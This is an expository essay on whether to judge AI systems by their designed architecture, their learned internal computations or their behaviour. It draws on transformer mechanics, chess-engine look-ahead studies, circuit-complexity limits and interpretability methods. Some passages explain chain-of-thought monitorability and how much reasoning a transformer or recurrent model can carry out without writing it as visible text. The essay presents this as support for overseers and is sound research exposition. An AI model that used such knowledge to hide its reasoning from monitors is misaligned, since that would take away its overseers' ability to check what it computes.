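# Judging AI systems by their architecture or by their learned internal computations

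## Design, trained weights and behaviour

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long sequences of arithmetic operations whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Engineers choose the operations and their order, so they know this part of the system exactly, and anyone with the code can check it. They have to discover by experiment, after training, what the billions of weights make those operations compute. "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

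Arguments about what a system can do may start from its design, its learned internal computations, or its behaviour. Suppose three people dispute whether a chatbot plans its answers. The first points out that its design contains no planning step. The second has found activity inside the network that corresponds to a word several lines ahead, and has shown that changing the activity changes the word. The third has given the chatbot tasks that seem to require a plan, and it passed. All three may be right, because they are making different claims.

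### What engineers fix and what training fills in

Before training begins, engineers decide how many layers of operations the network has, how wide each layer is, which parts feed into which, whether any output loops back to an earlier point, and how the system turns its final numbers into a word or a move. The weights start out as random numbers. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Training changes the weights but usually leaves the layers and connections as they were.

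In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook also distinguish the architecture that programmers specify before training from the structure that emerges during training. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. Researchers then examined the trained network and found neurons that responded to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain. Nobody had designed those neurons, and even a complete description of CLIP's layers would not have included them. They are part of a learned mechanism, which is a computation that training encodes in the weights and that causes some of the model's behaviour.

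### One forward pass of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. It takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. One such run is called a forward pass.

The system first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with each input, whereas the weights normally stay fixed after training.

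Each layer does two things to a token's vector. An operation by the name of attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector on its own. Neither overwrites what was there. Each adds its result, so that (leaving out some rescaling) a layer turns a vector *h* into *h″* in two steps:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*, and the vectors of earlier tokens)

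*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

An attention layer computes three vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", this can carry information from "trophy" to "it". *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out that attention is the only operation in the stack through which one token affects another.

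After the last layer, the network uses the final vector of the last token to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

As *Cartridges* (2025) explains, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so later tokens cannot change its keys and values, and the system can store them instead of recomputing them at each step. This store is the KV cache. *TokenGate* (2026) gives the usual names for the two phases of its use. During "prefill", the network processes the whole prompt and fills the cache. During "decode", it produces one token per step, reading the cache and adding a new entry each time. *Curved Inference* (2025) stresses that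 later passes use the old entries but never revise them.

The cache passes a good deal of intermediate results that are not written out as text from earlier tokens to later ones, but only to higher layers. If the network first computes a result in layer 20 while processing one token, layers 21 and above can use it when processing later tokens, but layer 5 cannot. Such a result can reach the early layers only through the sampled token, as Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) show in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

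The chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, is important in arguments about design because it lets the model run intermediate results back through all its layers. For example, a model multiplying 47 by 36 may write that 47 times 30 is 1,410, then that 47 times 6 is 282, and then add the two. Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a working memory, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer must pass through it.

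### The contrast with a recurrent network

A recurrent network, an older design for text and speech, stores information about earlier input in a hidden state, which is a fixed-size block of numbers. At each token, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the new input.

The KV cache grows with the text and retains an entry for every token. A hidden state never grows, so the network has to compress the past into it and loses some of the detail, as *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) notes of the recurrent layers in present-day language models. In exchange, a recurrent network can go on transforming its own earlier results from token to token with no written word in between. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, picture the tokens side by side with the layers stacked above them. In a transformer,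 a chain of computation that avoids the written tokens can be no longer than the climb through the layers. In a recurrent network it can also move to the right, one step per token. If one counts each layer and each move to the right as a single step, 50 layers and a text of 10,000 tokens allow a chain of about 50 steps in the transformer and about 10,050 in the recurrent network. (The length of the longest such chain is what the title means by "opaque serial depth".)

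Several strong models with downloadable weights combine attention and recurrence. According to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, Jamba interleaves the two kinds, and Falcon-H1 runs them in parallel. Judging such a model by its architecture requires knowing which of these paths its design contains, because the label "transformer" doesn't specify them.

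### Where the system ends

Layers are only part of what runs when someone uses a system. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses "architecture" to mean "the entire inference-time computational graph of a model". DiffusionGemma has the same base transformer as an ordinary model in Google's Gemma family, but the two generate text differently. The ordinary model writes one token after another. DiffusionGemma starts from a block of random tokens and refines the whole block for up to 48 rounds, passing vectors as well as tokens from each round to the next. Inspecting only the layers would not reveal this difference, which affects how much computation can take place between one finished piece of text and the next.

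Architecture here means the whole computation that engineers specify and that runs when the system is used: layers, connections, loops, sampling, and any memory or tools around the model. A language model that starts each conversation afresh cannot by itself carry a new fact from one conversation to the next. If engineers leave the weights unchanged but add a file that the system writes to and reloads at the next session, the fact can survive. The model with the file is a different system from the model alone, so a statement that is true of one may be false of the other.

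A broad definition includes parts that do less than their names suggest. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (2026), an audit of 25 modules with names from cognitive science in one agent system, describes the case of a module that runs and uses tokens on every task but contributes nothing to the answer. A box labelled "planner" in a diagram is therefore poor evidence of planning. The relevant evidence for an argument from design is the path that data takes through the code.

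### One chess program, three kinds of claim

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a leading open-source chess engine. It combines a neural network with a search routine, following the design of AlphaZero, which *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presented. People say that Leela "looks ahead", meaning that it chooses a move partly by working out what could follow. This statement can mean three different things.

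An architecture-based claim is one that the design alone supports, such as the claim that the complete Leela engine looks ahead. For any position, the network supplies a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. The search routine follows the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, follows the replies, and spends more visits on moves with a higher probability or a better forecast. The engine then plays the move with the most visits (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Anyone who reads the code can see that the engine computes on positions that have not yet occurred. The claim would hold even if Leela's weights were random, though the engine would then play very badly.

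This argument does not apply to the network without its search routine. The network alone receives one position, runs one forward pass and returns a probability for each move. Its design includes no step that sets up a future position, though its layers could learn to do something equivalent. Search did help to shape the weights. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) notes that a recent Leela network was trained to match the recorded results of searches. However, a network can reproduce the results of a search without searching.

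The claim that the bare network looks ahead is therefore a mechanism-based claim, which needs evidence about the computations inside the trained model. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides such evidence. The researchers studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, using about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In a causal intervention, they changed the network's internal activations to see whether its output changed as predicted, swapping in activations from a slightly altered position one square at a time. In layer 10, a swap on the square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount that would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Swaps on most other squares had far less effect. A probe,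 a small classifier that learns to read a property from activations, identified that landing square with 92% accuracy. Probes reached 15% on a network with the same architecture but random weights, so the difference must come from training.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult tactical positions for their tests. They do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they do not describe the exact algorithm it uses.

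A behavioural claim is supported by inputs and outputs alone. For example, testing the claim "Leela solves puzzles whose point lies several moves deep" takes only puzzles and a score. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave 10,000 puzzles to Leela and AlphaZero, with and without their search routines. They also trained their own transformer, which has no search routine, to predict the evaluations of Stockfish, another strong engine. The last column shows Elo, the usual rating of playing strength.

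| System | Search routine at use | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | no | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network only | no | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million weights | no | 95.4% | 2299 |

Search adds several hundred Elo points to a given program, but it is much harder to infer design from scores when comparing different programs. AlphaZero with search and the transformer without it solve almost the same share of puzzles, so nobody could tell from those percentages which one contains a search routine.

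A mechanism also does not guarantee the behaviour one would expect from it. Sandmann and colleagues identified which move Leela's network favoured after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct solution appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had reported. An observer who knew only about the mechanism would have predicted success, while the wrong answers alone might have led an observer to conclude that the network could not find the solution.

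### Which evidence for which claim

Claims about design, trained weights and behaviour differ in what would make them true, but less clearly in the methods researchers use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the usual opposition between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading", because researchers need behaviour to work out what a mechanism is for. In the chess experiments, for example, Jenner and colleagues used the network's answers to select their puzzles and measured each intervention by its effect on the output. Still, a puzzle score and an intervention support different conclusions, so it matters which kind of evidence is enough to establish a claim about recurrence, hidden reasoning, planning, world models or memory.

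People who make decisions about an AI system need to know whether to judge it by its architecture or by its learned computations. An evaluator who tests a model before release sees what it does on the chosen inputs. Barez and colleagues write that such tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. Developers may face the question before there is a trained model to test. Korbak and colleagues suggest that they weigh whether to go ahead with a new architecture if overseers could no longer monitor its chain of thought. A regulator has to specify either a feature of the design or a result, and what would count as proof of it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which Kästner and Crook quote, wanted human overseers of high-risk systems to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of what they oversee, and a diagram of the layers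 would not give them that understanding. Auditors often have the least information, because studying a mechanism requires reading and changing the model's activations, and an outsider who can only send inputs and read outputs can do neither.

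## What a design rules out, permits and makes likely

An architecture-based claim can be that no model with a given design could do something, that some model with the design could, or that training will probably produce one that does. *Wittgenstein and ML*, a short online essay, contains an example small enough to show all three. Two networks compare photographs of two children and estimate whether the children are siblings. The first turns the photographs into lists of pixel values, *x* and *y*, and computes

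score = *x*ᵀ *A* *y* + *b*

Here *A* is a table with one learned weight for every pairing of a pixel in one photograph with a pixel in the other, and *b* is another learned number. The second network uses the same formula but stores only the upper half of the table and mirrors it to get the rest.

The second design rules out an answer that depends on the order of the photographs, because exchanging them cannot change the network's score, whatever its weights are. The first design permits such an answer, and with random weights the exchange nearly always changes the score. Training makes this unlikely, because being siblings is mutual and the examples therefore push the network towards a nearly symmetric table. After training, the two networks may agree on almost every pair of children, and someone who sees only their answers could not tell which network had to learn the symmetry.

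If a design cannot compute something, no trained model with that design computes it. A trained model is its design plus one particular setting of the weights, so whatever holds for every setting holds for that one. But a model may not compute everything its design can, because training may have ended at a different setting of the weights from one that would compute it.

The valid inference needs a premise that is hard to prove, because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including settings that no training run would reach. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) describes the same obstacle in P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. Proving that P and NP differ would require showing, among much else, that no set of weights lets a neural network efficiently find large groups of mutual friends in a social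 network.

### What one forward pass can compute

The main impossibility results for transformers come from circuit complexity, the study of how many logic gates a problem requires and how deep the circuit must be. Depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, or the number of steps that must happen one after another.

*LED* (2026) gives the standard definitions of the three relevant classes of problem. All three limit the number of gates to a polynomial in the input length *n*.

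| Class | Depth as *n* grows | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | constant | NOT, and AND and OR gates that read any number of inputs |
| TC⁰ | constant | the same, plus majority gates, which make counting possible |
| NC¹ | proportional to log *n* | NOT, and AND and OR gates that read two inputs |

Every problem in AC⁰ is also in TC⁰, and every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. Attention lets each layer draw on the whole text at once, but the number of layers does not grow with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as a consequence of the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train on large hardware. Any other design that scales up in the same way will probably have similar limits.

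*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions: the number of layers is fixed, the context is at most polynomial in *n*, and each number inside the network has on the order of log *n* bits. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20, so the last condition is not far from the precision used in practice. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to a precision well beyond anything practical. With a constant number of bits, the limit is tighter and the transformer falls in AC⁰.

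The theorem covers one forward pass, or any fixed number of them. A model that writes a chain of thought runs one pass per token, so its sequential work grows with the length of the chain. According to *LED*, a number of written steps proportional to log *n* still leaves the model within TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that if the number of steps may be any polynomial in *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. A claim that transformers cannot do something should therefore specify how much the model may write.

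### Five cups and a ball

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone makes *n* swaps, each between two cups. The task is to name the cup the ball is under at the end. If the ball starts under cup 2 and the swaps are 2 with 4, 1 with 3, and 4 with 5, it moves to cup 4, stays there, and then moves to cup 5.

A recurrent network can keep the ball's position in its hidden state and update it at each swap. How well this works depends on details of the recurrent layer. Take Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer for language models, and let its state be a vector *s* of five numbers, with a 1 for the cup that hides the ball and a 0 for each of the others. Leaving out a forgetting factor and the term that writes new information, the layer computes

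new *s* = *s* − *β* (*k* · *s*) *k*

where *k* is a vector of length one and *β* sets the size of the change. To swap cups 2 and 4, let *k* have 1/√2 in place 2, −1/√2 in place 4, and zeros elsewhere. With *β* = 2 the layer exchanges the two entries exactly. With *β* = 1 it leaves ½ under each cup, and the ball's position is lost.

Some versions of the layer restrict *β* to the range from 0 to 1, and others allow values up to 2. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that the design can handle every tracking task with a fixed, finite set of states, at any length, if it uses the wider range. An earlier proof showed that layers with the narrower range cannot even distinguish an odd number of events from an even number. That proof assumed exact arithmetic, and the 2026 paper constructs a narrower-range layer that makes the distinction by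 exploiting the rounding that computers perform. Both results are correct, but an impossibility proof applies to a real system only to the extent that the system meets the proof's assumptions.

A transformer that answers in one forward pass would run out of layers if it updated the ball's position swap by swap, but it can merge swaps instead. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries is enough to combine any two rearrangements into one. The first layer merges each swap with the one before it, the second merges the results into groups of four, and *L* layers cover 2^*L* swaps. This works at every length if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the number of swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a general result of this kind in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). If the number of layers is fixed, a long enough sequence will need more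 layers than the model has.

Could a cleverer scheme manage every length with a fixed number of layers? *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites the relevant theorem, which David Barrington proved in 1989: combining a string of rearrangements of five objects is complete for NC¹, meaning that every problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. Following a single ball is no easier, since five copies of a ball tracker, one for each starting cup, would reveal the whole rearrangement. A constant-depth circuit that tracked the ball at every length would therefore bring all of NC¹ into TC⁰. (Five is the smallest number for which this holds. With four cups the problem is in TC⁰.)

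The difficulty goes away when the transformer can write intermediate steps. After each swap, it writes which cup holds the ball, so each forward pass needs only the last cup it wrote and the next swap. The layers stay the same, but the number of passes grows with *n*.

### An open conjecture

The claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot track the cups at every length depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different, which nobody has proved. AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory in 2026, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields as of October 7, includes the Unique Games Conjecture and a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, but it has no entry settling whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. In November Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic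 counterpart of P ≠ NP, but Fortnow (2026) explains in *VP ≠ VNP* that the result gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy*, from the same month, still lists TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ among its assumptions.

Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, and their expectation deserves weight, though perhaps less than it did a year earlier. Since 1999 researchers had derived many hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. If TC⁰ and NC¹ turned out to be equal, the case against the transformer would lose its premise. Transformers might still be unable to track the cups, because the theorem places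 them inside TC⁰ without showing that they can do everything in it.

One version of the argument does not depend on an unproven conjecture. With a constant number of bits, a fixed-depth transformer falls in AC⁰, and mathematicians proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot decide whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A system that could track a ball under shuffled cups could decide this. If each one stands for swapping cups 1 and 2, and each zero for swapping cups 3 and 4, a ball that starts under cup 1 ends there exactly when the number of ones is even. Real models do use a constant number of bits, but they have a maximum input length, and the proof concerns inputs that grow without limit.

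### From long inputs to one particular length

That mismatch affects all these results, which describe what happens as *n* grows without limit. For any single *n*, a low-depth circuit solves the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a lookup table with the right output for every possible input would work, though its size grows exponentially with *n*. Merging swaps in pairs takes a far smaller circuit. With that method, 50 layers could cover 2⁵⁰ swaps, about a quadrillion, which is more than any model can read. So even if transformers cannot track the cups in the theorem's sense, they could still do so for every sequence that anyone will ever test.

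He and colleagues measured where small transformers fail. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Each input token was one such rearrangement, and the network had to name the combined result, so a random guess would be right 1.7% of the time. During training, the researchers supplied the correct running result at every position to rule out a weak training signal as the cause of the failures. The third column below is calculated from the pairwise scheme.

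| Layers | Rearrangements tracked in one pass | Reach of pairwise merging | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 | collapses at *n* = 16 |
| 4 | about 30 | 16 | collapses at *n* = 64 |
| 8 | about 110 | 256 | still 88.6% at *n* = 64 |

These numbers could not have been derived from a theorem. The networks with two and four layers did better than pairwise merging, presumably by combining more than two rearrangements at a time, while the network with eight layers did worse. Networks that wrote down one running result per token always answered correctly at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced those results with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

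He and colleagues also prove that this fall to chance is unavoidable for long enough inputs, however the network was trained. This proof too assumes that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because otherwise a constant-depth circuit could solve the task. How long the input must be depends on the network's size and depth, so testing is the way to find out whether a given model falls to chance at a given *n*.

### What training tends to find

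Many different functions fit any set of training examples but give different outputs for inputs outside it. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these functions rather than others. The design, the data and the training method all contribute to this bias. Claims about what a design makes likely are claims about inductive bias. They need evidence from training runs, because a proof that good weights exist does not show that training will find them.

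He and colleagues found a clear case of such a failure. They tested another collection of 60 operations, for which a constant-depth circuit is known to exist. At *n* = 128, transformers that wrote down no running results scored 25%, because they computed the part of the answer that depends on how often each operation occurs and guessed the rest. In another experiment, on the five-object task, networks that wrote down only some of the running results stayed at chance. Lack of depth does not explain this well, because a four-layer network could combine about 30 rearrangements without writing anything.

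Large models can still fail at tasks their design permits. He and colleagues described the five-object task in words to Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and set no limit on its written reasoning. Writing out the steps makes the task solvable at any length that fits in the context. But the model was right 62% of the time with four rearrangements, 29% with eight, and never more than 7.5% beyond eight.

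Isolating the effect of a design requires holding size and data constant. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports such an experiment with several designs, each with 275 million weights. In the simplest task, variables receive a value once and never change. Even a transformer with low precision can in principle solve this task at every length. The researchers trained the networks on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Networks with Gated DeltaNet layers remained accurate throughout. Transformers learned the task within the training range but became less accurate on longer sequences. One version declined immediately beyond that range, while another, which encodes word positions differently, declined at roughly ten times the training length. Since the transformer design permits a general solution, the difference lies in what the networks learned.

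The transformers did not fully learn sequences that included swaps, even at the lengths they trained on. The Gated DeltaNet networks learned those lengths perfectly. On longer sequences, the version with the wider range of *β* stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length, while the narrower version began to fail immediately. These training results match the theory, but a design that can track swaps, and learns to do so from suitable data, does not necessarily learn it from ordinary text. The paper also tested Olmo-3-Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion weights that combines attention with the more capable version of Gated DeltaNet. It scored at chance on swaps at every length, as did the plain transformer Olmo-3. Frontier models from September 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, handled simple assignments well but fell to chance on swaps once the input reached between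 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The wording of a task can matter more than the model's layers. Small models that scored almost perfectly on write-once variables in one text format were close to chance when the same sequences were written as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet. A forecast based on inductive bias therefore has to specify the data as well as the design, and it is still only an educated guess about a new model.

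### Lookup tables, labels and redescriptions

Behaviour can also mislead people about what produces it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and outputs the next line. It therefore converses as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the people who compiled the list had done all the thinking. If he is right, good conversation alone cannot establish how a system arrives at its answers, and intelligence is not just the capacity to produce sensible replies.

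The usual reply is that no such table could exist, since it would need more entries than the universe has particles. Block anticipated this reply. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute a definition. But the size of the table matters a great deal when the question is what an actual system does. Five cups allow ten different swaps, so there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 swaps. A network with a trillion weights has only one weight for every hundred million sequences. If it reliably answers fresh, randomly chosen sequences, it must be using some regularity in the problem rather than looking up whole sequences in a table. Knowing the number of weights, which is a fact about the design, therefore makes the behavioural test much more informative. The test still doesn't show whether the network follows the ball swap by swap or merges the swaps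 in groups.

The labels in a design diagram can also mislead. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes code will do. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understands.

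The same objection applies to a box labelled "planner", even though people who know the system well usually choose such names. But it defeats only claims that depend on the name. If someone renamed every function in Leela's search routine, the code would still set up future positions and compare them, so it would still be true that the full engine looks ahead. The absence of a label doesn't show that a system lacks this ability, either. Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in Leela's network, although it has no component called a planner.

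Sceptics also argue that a language model "only predicts the next token". Each forward pass does output a probability for every possible next token, and most of the training rewards only matching existing text. A system can get much better at this by learning surface patterns in language, so anyone who attributes planning or reasoning to the model has to show that such patterns are not enough to explain its output.

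The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner accept that burden of proof but reject the stronger conclusion that such a model *could not* reason. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks some capacity because a plainer description of its operations is also true. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it consists of hammers that strike strings. "Predicting the next token" describes the form of a model's output but does not specify what the model must compute to get it right. For example, if a text lists twenty swaps and ends with "the ball is now under cup", the correct next token is the number of the cup that holds the ball.

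According to Millière and Buckner, the sceptic's argument becomes valid only with evidence that a system of the kind described cannot have the capacity in question. The circuit results provide such evidence for very long cup sequences processed in a single forward pass, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. They don't show this limit when the model may write down each step, even though it is predicting the next token in both cases.

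## What it takes to show a learned mechanism

A proof about an architecture can show what a model could do, but showing how a particular model does it requires studying its trained weights. Suppose someone claims that a language model answers the riddle "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" by first identifying Simba and then recalling who killed his father. Researchers might train a probe that decodes "Simba" from the activations. They might then show that the model uses this information, for example by replacing it with "Hamlet" and getting the answer "Claudius" instead of "Scar". They could also find a circuit, meaning the connected components that identify Simba, pass the result on and retrieve Scar. Finally, they could use their account to predict how the model will answer riddles they haven't tried.

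Each of these findings is stronger evidence than the one before it. A model may contain information it does not use. Researchers may know that it uses the information without knowing how it computes the answer, and an explanation that fits every example they studied may still fail on new ones.

### Probes and information that the model ignores

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many inputs for which they know the property of interest, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the property from those activations. They then test it on new inputs. They usually use a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

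A probe can score perfectly on information that has no effect on the model's output. Imagine a bank's network that receives two facts about each loan applicant. Let *a* be 1 if the applicant repaid their last loan and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if the applicant is married. The network has two hidden units and computes

*h*₁ = *a* + *b*

*h*₂ = *a* − *b*

score = (*h*₁ + *h*₂) / 2

| Repaid (*a*) | Married (*b*) | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Score |
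|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The score always equals *a*, so marriage doesn't affect the decision. Yet a probe that computes (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / 2 recovers *b* exactly, and an examiner who relied on the probe alone might accuse the bank of discriminating against single people.

The examiner can find the mistake by changing the hidden units. For an unmarried applicant who repaid, the units are (1, 1) and the score is 1. Changing them to (2, 0), the values for a married applicant who repaid, leaves the score at 1. Changing them to (0, 0), the values for an unmarried applicant who did not repay, lowers the score to 0. The network therefore uses the repayment record and ignores marriage.

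Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, expose another weakness of probes. The researcher gives the inputs random labels and trains the same kind of probe to predict them. The network would not have learned to represent these labels, so a high score means that the probe can fit almost anything. There are 16 ways to assign one of two labels to each of four applicants, and a linear probe on *h*₁ and *h*₂ can fit 14 of them perfectly, so its perfect score for marriage was almost guaranteed. With thousands of inputs, a linear probe would fail on random labels, but a large and flexible one might still memorise them.

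The comparison with random weights in the chess experiments was a related check. Neither check can show that a model uses what the probe decodes, because showing that requires an intervention.

### What to put in place of an activation

Researchers who intervene on a group of neurons (here, the hidden units of an MLP) have to choose what to replace the neurons' activations with, and this choice can reverse the conclusion. They can set the activations to zero, use an average over many inputs, or copy the values from a run on another input, which is known as patching.

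In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two possible answers each, and selected 12 neurons with a large effect on the answers. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect also held for rephrased and entirely new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the preference barely moved. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital such as Paris. Zeroing them apparently lowered the preference because it removed a roughly constant input that later layers relied on, rather than because it removed the model's knowledge of capitals.

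Yavuz's second experiment followed up a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B answered the Lion King riddle with "Scar", but after Goodfire removed 18 neurons it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz wrote 20 similar riddles and kept those that three smaller models could solve. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?", to see whether the model would prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

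| Model | Riddles on which the 12 neurons flip the answer | Same test with random neurons | Smallest subset that flips it | Flipped riddles where two subsets with no shared neuron each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

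Unlike the capital-city neurons, these groups had far more effect on their own riddle than on others. But patching in values from an unrelated riddle also did considerable damage, so part of the effect came from disrupting the correct answer rather than pushing the model specifically towards "Simba". The last two columns show that a successful intervention identifies neurons that are *sufficient* to change an answer. This doesn't mean that the model needs all of them or that no others would work.

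### Circuits, sparse features and attribution graphs

Intervening on one group of neurons does not show where their activity came from or what later layers do with it. A circuit is an account of these connections, but Barez and colleagues point out that such an account can take other forms. In the 1990s, for example, researchers sorted the hidden states of recurrent networks into a few groups and described the network as a machine that moves from one state to another as it reads its input.

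Researchers have to choose units of analysis before they can trace the connections between them. Anthropic (2023) argued against using neurons, the obvious candidates, because many respond to a mixture of seemingly unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons.

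A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. It turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and then reconstructs *x* from the list:

*f* = max(0, *Ex* + *c*)

reconstruction of *x* = *Df* + *d*

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *c* and *d* to make the reconstruction accurate while penalising active features, so that only a few features are above zero for any given token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name the feature. Good overall scores on reconstruction and readability do not prove that the features reflect something the model learned, so a network with random weights is a useful comparison here too.

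A transcoder has the same form but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) extends the idea to attention. It replaces every layer of GPT-2, an early language model, with three kinds of transcoder: one for queries and keys, one for values and one for the MLP.

An attribution graph uses transcoders to trace a single answer. Researchers run the prompt with the transcoders in place of the MLPs, and fix the attention proportions at their values from the original run. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a simple product. If feature *i* has activation *fᵢ* and adds the vector *dᵢ* per unit of activation, and feature *j* responds to the direction *eⱼ*, then

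contribution of *i* to *j* = *fᵢ* (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*)

For example, if a "Simba" feature has activation 3 and the product *dᵢ* · *eⱼ* is 0.5, it would add 1.5 to the input of a "Scar" feature. The researchers work backwards from the answer, drop the weak connections and group similar features. The resulting graph leads from the words of the prompt through intermediate concepts to the answer.

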